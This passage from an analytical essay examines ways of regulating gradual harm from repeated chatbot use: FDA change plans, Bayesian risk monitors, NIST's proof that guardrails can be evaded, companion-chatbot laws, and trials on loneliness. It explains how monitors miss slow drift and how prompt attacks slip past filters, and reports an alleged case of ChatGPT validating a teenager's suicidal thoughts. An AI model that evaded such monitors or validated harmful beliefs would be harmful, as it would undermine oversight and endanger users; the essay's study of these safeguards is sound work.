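Defenders of change plans can reply that a plan need not list every way a system may change, because it can set limits on results that must hold whatever the cause. For example, a plan might require a therapy chatbot to direct patients to urgent help in at least 99% of test conversations about self-harm, whatever its memory contains.

In its discussion paper, the FDA is open to this approach. Manufacturers would choose from ten groups of tests before release, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). These include tests of how quickly a device recognises an emergency that develops during a conversation and whether it drifts out of its role over many turns. After a change, the manufacturer could repeat the tests and compare the results. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA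 review, has also argued for nightly tests, which could detect when a supplier changes the underlying model without notice.

Limits on outcomes largely solve the problem of the trillion possible memories, because testers can use a sample. If they draw 3,000 realistic memories at random and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, however many memories are possible. But 0.1% of a million users is 1,000 people, who may have something in common, such as a history of delusions. The estimate also holds only while the sample resembles real users' memories.

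Choosing the limits is harder. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how manufacturers should set acceptance criteria for devices with such varied outputs. Doctors can usually establish whether a scan shows a tumour, but they have no comparable standard for the right thing to say to someone who has quarrelled with her sister. Lenz also notes that the FDA's quality rules require new verification when a design changes, whereas generative AI may drift without a distinct modification. A plan based on outcomes would therefore need scheduled tests as well as tests before each update.

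It would probably also need new guidance, since the FDA currently recommends that plans contain specific modifications. A nightly test measures only the chatbot's replies, so the limits would still depend on slower research into how those replies affect patients, of the kind Ibrahim and colleagues propose.

### The office manager's assistant under a change plan

The FDA currently has no authority over commercial chatbots, so the provider of the office manager's assistant would be adopting such a plan voluntarily unless the AI Act required something similar. A plan would be most useful for deciding when to repeat the six-month study of volunteers. Suppose the study finds no harm from a version that advises against contact with family in 10% of simulated histories. The provider could commit to releasing later models only if their rate is 12% or lower.

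The first replacement scores 11.5% and passes. The second scores 13% and fails, although it is only 1.5 points worse than the model it would replace. The provider must then retrain it or run a new study. The two-point margin is a judgment, because a study of a version that scored 10% can't show that 12% is safe. But the provider has at least made that judgment before it has a new model to sell.

The provider could also restrict how memory works without knowing what the office manager will type. For example, notes about her health and other people might expire after 60 days unless she confirms them. Her March remark about her sister would be gone before she asked about the visit in June, but the April note about the drive to hospital might be gone too. She turned on memory to avoid explaining her migraines again, yet she would have to do so unless she confirmed those notes every two months.

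Neither rule covers changes in the office manager herself. If she stops phoning her sister in the spring, no model has changed and no note has been kept past its limit, so the plan doesn't require the provider to check anything until the next release.

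## The view that risk should be re-estimated while the system runs

If a risk can rise between releases, it could also be re-estimated between them. Supporters of continuous estimation would replace the score assigned before release with one that the provider updates from the behaviour it observes while the system runs. The provider would decide in advance what to do if the score gets too high, such as removing a data source or switching off memory. Existing monitoring duties require some providers to collect evidence, but don't specify how that evidence, such as ten worrying conversations, should change a risk score.

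### Expected harm and a risk budget

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected size of the harm that results from a system's behaviour:

$$R=\mathbb{E}[L]=\sum_{\omega}L(\omega)\,p(\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is a possible outcome, $p(\omega)$ is its probability, and $L(\omega)$ is its loss, a number measuring how harmful the outcome is. The definition combines likelihood and severity by multiplying them for each outcome and adding up the results.

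Suppose an assistant can cause two harms in a session. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving advice that wastes the user's afternoon, which the provider scores as a loss of 10, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading her to give up a treatment she needs, scored as 500. The expected harm per session is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. The provider sets a risk budget of 0.10, the highest expected harm it will accept. If the chance of the second harm triples after months of use, expected harm rises to 0.16 and exceeds the budget.

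The provider can't measure these chances directly, and waiting to count abandoned treatments would let many people come to harm. It can instead assume that each deployment is in a hidden state, either normal or raised-risk, and infer the state from warning signals. A signal is anything observable that happens more often when risk is raised, such as an answer that repeats a user's doubtful belief as fact.

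### Updating the estimate from warning signals

Suppose the provider starts with a 5% chance that a deployment is in the raised-risk state. Signals appear in 2% of normal sessions and 6% of raised-risk ones. The provider then finds signals in 6 of the first 100 sessions. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by how much better the raised-risk state explains each session:

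$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\left(\frac{0.06}{0.02}\right)^{6}\times\left(\frac{0.94}{0.98}\right)^{94}\approx 0.763$$

Odds of 0.763 to 1 equal a probability of about 43%. Each signal triples the odds and each quiet session lowers them by about 4%, so roughly 26 quiet sessions cancel one signal. If only two sessions had contained signals, the probability would have fallen below 1%.

The provider can now compare the estimate with its budget. With a 57% chance of the normal state and a 43% chance of the raised one, expected harm is 0.57 × 0.06 + 0.43 × 0.16, or about 0.103, just over the limit of 0.10. Five signals would have put the chance of the raised state at 20% and expected harm at 0.08. With these figures, the provider must therefore act on the sixth signal in 100 sessions to stay within its budget.

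A different threshold would produce different mistakes. Suppose the provider runs 10,000 deployments, 500 of them in the raised-risk state, and counts signals after every 100 sessions.

| Signals needed for an alarm | False alarms at the first check | Raised-risk deployments found at the first check | Average sessions before a raised-risk deployment triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,340 | 428 of 500 | 117 |
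| 6 | 147 | 280 of 500 | 179 |
| 8 | 9 | 126 of 500 | 397 |

Raising the threshold from six signals to eight nearly eliminates false alarms, but an average raised-risk deployment then runs for another 218 sessions before anyone responds. The best threshold depends on the response. If the assistant only asks the user whether an old note is still true, 1,340 unnecessary questions may be acceptable, but needlessly switching off the assistant's memory for 1,340 people would be much worse.

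The calculation also assumes that a deployment stays in one state, which is a poor assumption when risk evolves. Suppose a deployment runs normally for 1,000 sessions with 20 signals, then becomes risky, and signals rise to 6 per 100 sessions. By then the estimated probability that the deployment is risky is so close to zero that it takes about 800 more sessions to reach 40%, the point at which expected harm exceeds the budget. If the provider's model instead includes a 1% chance that a normal deployment turns risky before each block of 100 sessions, the estimate passes 40% after 200 more sessions.

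Simpler alarms don't model a hidden state. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues score a model's output for safety step by step and raise an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold, chosen to control the monitor's errors. The alarm can stop the output or send it to a human reviewer. Applied to a year of answers, such a rule would never react to a long run of scores slightly above the threshold, and it would produce more false alarms the longer it ran. If a normal answer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring below the threshold, someone who received 2,900 answers would have about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm.

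### How CENTRY divides risk

Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY is a much more elaborate version of the Bayesian calculation. It treats the monitored system as a black box. The monitor sees the system's inputs and outputs and can change its configuration, but cannot dictate its replies.

CENTRY's model has four hidden states. One is fast and follows ordinary fluctuations in the interaction, such as a run of strange questions. The other three are slow and represent the risk from data, from hardware and from the model or algorithm. For example, if the fast state keeps half of any disturbance at each step and a slow state keeps 99%, then after ten steps about 0.1% of the disturbance remains in the fast state and 90% in the slow one. The slow states can therefore accumulate evidence over many interactions, and a single odd conversation would hardly affect them.

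Each of the three sources has its own risk budget. Banerjee and Raju describe the split as an allocation for diagnosis and budgeting, and do not claim that the sources cause harm independently. Without separate budgets, a system could rely on dangerously bad data and still stay within its overall budget, if its hardware and model used less than their share.

At every step, the monitor predicts the next interaction, compares the prediction with what happens, updates the hidden states and chooses a response. It also updates its own model. Banerjee and Raju call the gap between prediction and event "surprise" but don't treat it as a measure of risk, because the monitor may fail to predict a harmless answer or correctly predict a harmful one.

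The worked example is an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. When asked about taking two medicines together, it replies that no special review or monitoring is needed, without citing a source. The monitor had given such confident, uncited replies a probability of only 4%, so it flags this one for investigation. It then rates data risk at 0.977, above a threshold of 0.3, while the ratings for hardware and the model stay low. The monitor disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer with high confidence. With these changes, the predicted data-risk rating falls to about 0.02.

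Banerjee and Raju invented all of these numbers. They say they have not validated CENTRY experimentally on large-scale AI systems or benchmark datasets, and nobody has yet tested it on a deployed system. They instead offer 28 theorems, each of which holds under stated assumptions.

The central safety theorem shows how strong those assumptions are. Suppose a provider wants at least a 95% chance that all three risks stay within budget for each of the next ten interactions, which makes 30 conditions. If the provider divides the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among them, each condition may fail with a probability of at most 0.17%, and the monitor's probability estimates must be accurate to within that margin. Over a year of 2,920 interactions, the margin shrinks to about 6 in a million. The provider must also have interventions that keep the estimates that low.

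Another pair of theorems bounds the false alarm rate and the detection time for a given threshold. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the normal level, false alarms occur at most 6.8% of the time, and at three standard deviations, at most 0.6%. But the guaranteed detection time grows as the threshold approaches the level at which the raised risk settles, and there is no guarantee once the two are too close. The detection theorem also assumes that the monitor's model contains the correct new value from the moment the risk changes, and working out that value would be much of the difficulty in a real deployment.

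Finally, none of the slow states represents the user. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the model covers human oversight and the context of use only indirectly, and suggest adding components for them. Without such a component, CENTRY could attribute a user's growing reliance to the data or the model, or treat it as part of normal conversation.

### Choosing replies by where a relationship may lead

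The hidden state in Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, does represent the user, or more exactly her relationship with the system. It has five stages:

1. She uses the system as a tool.
2. She attributes thoughts and feelings to it.
3. She adapts her behaviour to the social role she sees it as having.
4. Her emotional attachment extends into daily life.
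5. The system displaces her human relationships.

The experiments count only the fifth stage as harmful. The system never observes the stage directly, so it estimates the probability of each one from cues in the user's messages, such as disclosing something painful or treating the system as a companion.

Before each reply, the system considers plans consisting of five types of response, which range from reinforcing companionship to directing the user towards other people. Each plan covers the next two to seven turns, and the calculation assumes protective replies after that, up to eight turns in all. The system discards any plan whose chance of leading to the fifth stage exceeds a limit, for example 5%, under any of three models of how the user might react. It then picks the type of reply that leaves open the greatest combined weight of safe and useful plans, and plans again after reading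 the user's next message. A neural network speeds up the choice, and its choices matched those of the exact calculation in 91% to 100% of the situations tested.

Picano and Niyato tested this on simulated users with low, medium and high susceptibility, running 600 conversations of 30 turns for each method. When a system always gave the reply with the highest usefulness score, 99.8% of simulated users reached the harmful stage. A more demanding comparison was with a filter that also remembers the conversation but looks only one turn ahead. The table shows results with a 5% limit, with usefulness scored from 0 to 1.

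| Effect of protective replies | Turns planned | Harm, shielded planning | Harm, one-turn filter | Usefulness, planning and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0.670 and 0.675 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.624 and 0.619 |
| Weak | 2 | 2.7% | 17.8% | 0.625 and 0.629 |
| Weak | 7 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0.619 and 0.616 |

Planning ahead makes no statistically significant difference at this limit when protective replies work well, because the filter can respond after trouble starts and still reverse it. If the replies work badly, the filter responds too late. This is a good argument for estimating where a conversation is heading, at least for harms that are hard to undo.

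In the setting with strong protective replies and two planned turns, the planner's estimate of the most likely stage was wrong on 44% of turns. It still kept harm low because it weighed all the stages instead of acting only on the most likely one. On 5% of turns, however, no type of reply met the safety limit.

These results depend on how the simulated users behave. Picano and Niyato used a figure from earlier research for how much more likely escalation is after a reinforcing reply than after a neutral one (7.4 times), but the literature gave no rate for neutral replies, so they chose 6%. They also assigned usefulness scores of 1.00 to reinforcing companionship and 0.25 to directing the user to other people. The conflict between safety and usefulness therefore comes partly from their scoring, since a lonely person may find a suggestion to call a friend very useful. They checked their cue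 detection on 177 real messages, but language models supplied the reference labels. They conclude that the method still needs validation on data from real users over time.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof as support for moving AI security from a "one and done" model to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof, from senior NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev applies it to guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from responding to prohibited prompts.

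The argument uses statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of some of the infinitely many prohibited prompts. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all possible proofs and output the first prompt for which it found such a proof. The program's length is a fixed number of bits plus the bits needed to write down $n$, which is only about 20 when $n$ is a million. For a large enough $n$, the program is shorter than $n$ bits and yet outputs the prompt, which contradicts the statement. So no checker can prove every true statement about prohibited prompts.

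Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The theorem alone does not establish this, because a filter can block a prompt without proving how long a program must be to output it. The theorem would also apply to a filter that refused every prompt, even though no attack would get past it. The practical argument is stronger. Vassilev points out that attackers can hide their intent in metaphor, role-play or ambiguous wording, and cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

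Vassilev advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and limit the damage when one succeeds, until finding another costs more than attackers can afford. This advice is sensible for security, but the proof supports updating more than monitoring. Vassilev counts monitoring mechanisms among the guardrails, so a fixed monitor has the same theoretical limit as a fixed filter.

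The proof doesn't address gradual harm to users. It doesn't account for probability, severity or length of use, and it assumes an attacker who wants prohibited output. The nearest case on Vassilev's list is an attack that escalates over several turns by building on the model's own replies. The office manager isn't an attacker, and even a perfect guardrail would let through all her questions about migraines and her sister because none is prohibited.

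### Numbers that the provider has to supply

Continuous estimation requires someone to put a number on how bad each harm is. In the example of the two harms, the provider gave abandoned treatment a loss of 500. If it had chosen 250, expected harm would be 0.035 in the normal state and 0.085 in the raised state. The estimate could then never exceed the budget of 0.10, no matter how many signals the system received.

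Defenders of continuous updating can answer that a fixed score also depends on someone's judgment of how bad the harm is. An assessor makes that judgment when entering "severity 4" in a risk matrix, and a stated loss of 500 is easier to challenge. Banerjee and Raju accept that users of their method must specify and calibrate harm for each field. But continuous updating won't correct a badly chosen loss, because the signals carry information only about how likely the raised-risk state is.

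The signal rates matter just as much. If signals appear in 3% of normal sessions instead of 2%, the chance of raised risk given the same six signals falls from 43% to 15%. A provider could estimate the rates by deliberately making a test system worse and counting the signals. Banerjee and Raju propose similar experiments, in which researchers degrade the data, hardware or model separately and check whether the right rating rises. But researchers can't ethically make real users lonelier to calibrate a monitor, so the rates for harm to people would have to come from observation.

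More worryingly, the harm may reduce the signals. Someone who has withdrawn from her friends may stop mentioning them, and a monitor that looks for one-sided advice about friendships will then find less of it. After 100 sessions without a signal, the estimate would fall from 5% to below 0.1%, so the provider would become more confident while the harm got worse.

The best reply is to check the estimate against something other than the conversations. Each month, the provider could ask a small random sample of users how often they see friends and compare their answers with the monitor's ratings. Banerjee and Raju describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues that similarly combines many machine-made labels with a few true ones. The sample would show whether the ratings follow the harm at all, although its small size and the intrusiveness of the questions would limit what the provider could learn.

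A monitor that keeps learning can also miss a slow decline. If an assistant becomes slightly more agreeable every week and the monitor updates its predictions every week, no single week looks unusual. CENTRY rates risk at every step, whether or not an interaction is surprising, but this helps only if the ratings are well calibrated. A simpler safeguard is to keep the original predictions and compare each month's behavior with them as well, much as the FDA recommends testing an updated device against the original.

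Uncertain estimates are less of a problem when the response is mild. A 43% chance of raised risk is enough reason to ask someone whether a six-month-old note is still true, but not to close her account. The response in CENTRY's example is mild because the provider can easily reconnect the source that the monitor disabled.

### The office manager's assistant under continuous estimation

Suppose the office manager has one session a day, and the provider counts a signal whenever the assistant relies on an old note about her health or relationships without checking it. With the rates from the Bayesian example, six signals by her hundredth session, on 10 April, would raise the estimate to 43% and take expected harm over the budget. The assistant would then stop using such notes until she confirmed them. Under the change plan, nothing would have happened in April, because the provider hadn't changed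 the model.

If the next 100 sessions contained only two signals, the estimate would fall to about 10% by 19 July. But an assistant that can't use unconfirmed notes will produce fewer of these signals whether or not she has seen a doctor. To find out whether the intervention helped her, the provider would have to ask her or run a trial on other users.

Shielded trajectory sampling might not respond at all. The user writes about emails, migraines and a family quarrel, and doesn't treat the assistant as a friend, so the planner could easily keep her at the first stage. But she could stop phoning her sister without ever becoming attached to the assistant.

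The provider would also have to recalibrate the monitor each time it replaced the model, since 2% and 6% describe how often the old model produced signals. It could do this fairly quickly with simulated histories. Nothing in the method prevents the provider from changing the budget, too. Expected harm in April was 0.103, so raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 would cancel the response.

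## The view that companion chatbots need fixed legal duties

Lawmakers in California, New York and China have given providers of companion chatbots specific duties, such as showing a reminder after three hours of conversation. Supporters want the law to prescribe safeguards wherever harm from repeated use is foreseeable, rather than let each provider score the risk and set its own risk budget.

Their argument rests largely on incentives. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill, cites research in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair quarrels but more trusting of the chatbots. A provider that reduces flattery may therefore lose users to a competitor that doesn't, unless the law binds both. Fixed duties are also easier to check than risk scores. Any parent can find out whether a chatbot remembers last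 week's conversation, while an outsider would struggle to prove that a provider should have scored a risk at 20 instead of 8.

### What the laws require

New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires operators of "AI companions" to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. The other main duty, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, is to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service.

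The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first law on companion chatbots, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. Operators must have a suicide and self-harm protocol for all users. For users they know are minors, they must also take measures against sexual content and give reminders every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

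China issued its measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they apply to services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The word "ongoing" did not appear in the draft definition, in Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments, anti-addiction measures and extra protection for minors and elderly users among the final duties. The draft had called for an alert after two consecutive hours of use, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026).

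California then passed a second, much more detailed law, SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. A legal complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. If the allegation is true, the harm developed gradually and ended in a crisis. The new law includes duties that address both gradual harm and crises.

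*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators to turn off memory and push notifications for users under 18 and to limit them to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these defaults. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost an operator $500 million. Children who suffer actual harm from certain violations can also sue, though for emotional harm they must show serious distress.

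| | New York, 2025 law | California, SB 243 | China, 2026 measures | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 |
| Whom it protects | All users | All users, with extra duties for known minors | All users, with extra protection for minors and the elderly | Users under 18 |
| Measures based on time | "Not human" notice every three hours | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Anti-addiction measures | One hour per session and two per day |
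| Reports or assessments | None | Annual report on crisis referrals from July 2027 | Safety assessment | Risk assessment before release; independent audit every two years |

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. The deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the new time limits do not start until 1 July, so California will apparently require no timed reminder for the six months in between.

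New York's second law uses a different mechanism. The governor signed it in late October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, such as pretending to be human. Such bans apply from the first message, so nobody has to decide how much use is too much.

### Which duties respond to accumulation

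A crisis protocol responds to a single event. If a user types that she wants to die, the operator must refer her to a helpline, regardless of how long she has used the chatbot. When there is a credible and imminent threat to a child's life, Adam's Law also requires the operator to notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a helpline. These duties may well save lives, but they apply only once the danger is visible in the conversation.

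California's annual reports cover a longer period but mostly count the same events. Operators will report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, without any information that identifies users. A total of 12,000 could mean that 12,000 people each received one referral, or that 1,000 people received one every month. Only the second would suggest a problem that persists with use, and readers couldn't tell from the report which had happened. The total could also double because the number of users doubled.

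The rules on memory deal with accumulation most directly. For children under 16, memory is off unless a parent turns it on, so a belief a child types in March can't influence the chatbot's answers in June. Operators may turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective controls against "degradation" of their safety measures, such as preventing memory from reinforcing earlier conversations on topics they have identified as risky for children. Legislators have recognised that safeguards can weaken over repeated interactions, but operators still choose the topics, so this control won't apply to family quarrels, for example, unless the operator lists them.

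Adam's Law also deals with dependence, but only through what the chatbot writes. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks or claiming a unique understanding of the child. Reviewers can find such messages in a log, but a child can become dependent without receiving any, and neither Californian law requires operators to detect dependence itself. An early version of SB 243 came closer to addressing the cause of dependence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required operators to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which can keep them coming back. Legislators dropped this duty before the bill passed.

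### Evidence for reminders and time limits

The committee's analysis of SB 1119 gives no evidence that a reminder after three hours reduces harm, or that limits of one and two hours are better than limits of two and four. TechNet, an industry group, complained that legislators were adding new duties before anyone had data on whether SB 243 worked.

Some of the material in the analysis casts doubt on "not human" notices. It quotes researchers who write that users often know, when they reflect, that a companion isn't a person, yet still find the relationship meaningful. It also quotes Minnesota's attorney general, who warns in a report that these products convey a misleading sense of humanness despite their reminders. Neither passage describes an experiment on timed reminders, so they don't show that such notices fail, but they suggest that a notice meant to correct a false belief will help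 little if the user doesn't hold that belief.

A break reminder could work by interrupting someone who has lost track of time. Operators could test this cheaply by randomly assigning adult users to a reminder after one, two or three hours, then comparing how soon they stop, whether they return the same night and how they sleep. Until somebody publishes such a trial, the three-hour interval is a reasonable guess, and the reminder is cheap and has few obvious risks.

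Even an effective reminder would miss harm that builds up over short sessions. If the office manager spends five minutes on each of her eight daily questions, she uses the assistant for 40 minutes a day, or about 243 hours a year, without ever reaching a three-hour reminder, a one-hour session limit or a two-hour daily limit. Someone who spends a single afternoon planning a holiday with the same assistant could exceed all three.

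The daily limit improves on SB 243 because it adds separate sessions together. SB 243 doesn't define when an interaction is "continuing", so a short pause might restart the count. But the daily limit resets every day. A child whose use rises from ten minutes a day to 110 over six months never reaches it, and one who uses the full two hours every day spends 730 hours a year with the chatbot. The limit also covers only chatbots under one operator's control, so a child can use a rival's app for another two hours.

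Hours of use measure exposure, and the same number of hours can have very different effects. A teenager who practises Spanish with a chatbot for two hours a day may benefit, while another may be harmed by spending ten minutes a day asking it whether her friends secretly dislike her. An operator could easily total each user's hours every month and look for a rise, but this would at best identify people the operator should ask about their use.

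### Objections and how legislators answered them

American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, objected that a clause against "excessively sycophantic" replies was too vague to follow and might violate the constitutional right to free speech. Committee staff replied that a chatbot generating text word by word isn't passing on a message that a person chose beforehand, so the state may restrict its output. The staff acknowledge that courts are only beginning to consider the question. In a Florida case over the suicide of a 14-year-old, a judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence, but the case later settled. The staff's argument is weaker when a company carefully shapes its chatbot's replies to express its own views, a possibility raised by legal scholars the staff cite.

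Legislators then changed the clause. The June version defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires where the main purpose or effect is to increase engagement. The signed law refers to "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This wording is easier to apply to a single message, but it covers less of the problem, because an assistant could validate a girl's worst opinion of her sister for six months without ever praising the girl.

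A change made in response to complaints about cost had a similar drawback. The June version required operators to assess risk every year, taking into account data from actual use. The final law requires an assessment only before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. This is cheaper, but it does not require operators to check every year for harm that has built up since the last release. Audits every two years partly make up for this. The first audit of existing chatbots is due by 1 January 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

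Although the law sets fixed limits, the assessment still leaves some scoring to the provider. Operators must evaluate psychological harm that is "severe and reasonably foreseeable" for "a reasonable child". A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this standard nearly impossible to interpret because children differ widely in development and resilience. The complaint is somewhat persuasive for slow harms, since a child's loneliness may deepen for a year without becoming severe on any one day.

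Privacy is another concern, because an operator must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child, so adults will face age checks too. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that checks for apps will mostly rely on a signal from the phone or computer that gives only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. On the web, where that signal may be missing, proposed regulations would allow methods such as facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic proofs of age that reveal nothing else about the user. New York's second law requires providers to offer at least one method that doesn't need a government document and to delete the age data afterwards. Deletion reduces the danger of a leak, but it won't satisfy people who object to having their faces scanned to use a chatbot.

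Time limits can also restrict beneficial use. TechNet pointed out that they would apply to a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for schoolwork, and argued that fixed limits displace the risk assessment, which is meant to tailor safeguards to each product. The committee's analysis acknowledges that companions can comfort people during illness, grief or isolation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he feared it might amount to a total ban for minors.

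Adam's Law lets parents adjust every limit, and OpenAI supported it as a way to combine protection with access to useful tools. TechNet's argument about displacement is therefore not very strong, because a legal default can serve as a minimum while the assessment identifies what else a product needs. Teenagers with no linked parent account are a harder case because their defaults can't change. Some of these teenagers probably have the least support at home and the most to gain from a longer conversation.

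### An adult with a general assistant

The office manager's assistant probably counts as a companion chatbot under California's SB 243, although nobody sold it to her as one. According to the committee's analysis, general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini can meet the definition, and Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some of them. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but that exclusion probably doesn't apply here because she also asks the assistant about her migraines and her sister.

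Whether China's measures cover the assistant depends on whether it imitates a person closely enough and whether its daily advice about a quarrel amounts to ongoing emotional interaction. Two Chinese legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), criticise the measures' unclear definitions in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* and propose a general definition with a list of examples. New York's term is "AI companion", but whether the assistant qualifies hardly matters to her, because her conversations never last three hours and she would at most see a daily notice of something she already knows.

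California's definition doesn't help her much either. SB 243 wouldn't change her assistant, because she is an adult who knows she is talking to software and has never mentioned suicide. If she were 15, memory would be off under Adam's Law, and the operator would have to take reasonable measures so that the chatbot doesn't discourage her from telling a doctor about her headaches.

Age is a crude guide to who is vulnerable. 董 and 汪 criticise the Chinese measures for this and want them to consider mental condition as well. That would protect some adults whom an age limit misses, but providers would have to find out about users' mental health, which is far more intrusive than asking their age.

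The group Oakland Privacy suggested extending SB 1119 to all users. An operator that doesn't determine ages must already give everyone the child settings. The office manager would then start with memory off, but she would probably prove her age and turn it back on. Legislators who wanted to overrule that choice would need good evidence that repeated use with memory harms adults like her.

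## Does repeated use harm the people who use AI?

The best evidence on this question comes from randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use a chatbot or do something else. A later difference between the groups is therefore probably due to the assignment rather than to the kind of person who chooses to use AI. The trials so far mostly find small average effects. Different trials compare chatbots with very different alternatives, which explains much of the apparent disagreement in their results.

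Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small. If a chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their friends by that much, a randomly chosen user would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen non-user about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

### Loneliness and well-being

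The largest trial produced the worst result for chatbots. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Compared with the control group, those asked to have the conversations became lonelier, more isolated, lower in mood and less satisfied with life. According to Fortune (2026), 12,365 people took part, half in each group, and those who talked to chatbots rated the conversations as enjoyable.

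With about 6,000 people in each group, researchers can detect differences as small as 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be very small. The assignment also combined using AI with discussing one's personal life every day, so some people in the treatment group may have felt worse because they were dwelling on their problems, regardless of whether an AI was answering.

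A smaller trial came closer to separating the two. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* had 296 first-semester university students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another person, or writing a brief journal entry. PsyPost reports that the students who texted a person became less lonely. Those who texted Sam ended up as lonely as the journal writers, although their mood improved right after each chat.

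*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. The researchers assigned people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks on either the companion app Replika or word games such as Wordle, and analysed the 155 who finished. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. In a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group and 62% of the word-game group said they had continued after the trial. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that companion apps quickly hook ordinary people.

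These null results don't contradict the French one. One trial had roughly 100 students per group and the other roughly 80 adults per group, so either would often miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and the French effect could be well below that.

Other researchers have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2026) reports that companion apps relieve loneliness about as well as interacting with another person, and better than the other alternatives tested. In the experiment in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot were happier afterwards than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal.

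Apps designed for well-being may do better than general assistants. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot leads students into short exercises based on well-being research. According to Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 486 US undergraduates to the app or a waiting list, and those with the app reported significant benefits. A waiting list is a fairly generous comparison for the app, because the people on it know they are missing out. The trial also can't separate the chatbot's effects from those of the exercises.

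The benefits and harms partly concern different outcomes. For example, the students who texted Sam felt better after every conversation but were no less lonely at the end of the month.

### Attachment and satisfaction with other people

Some trials give nearly everyone a chatbot and vary how it behaves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal, and gave each person one of five versions.

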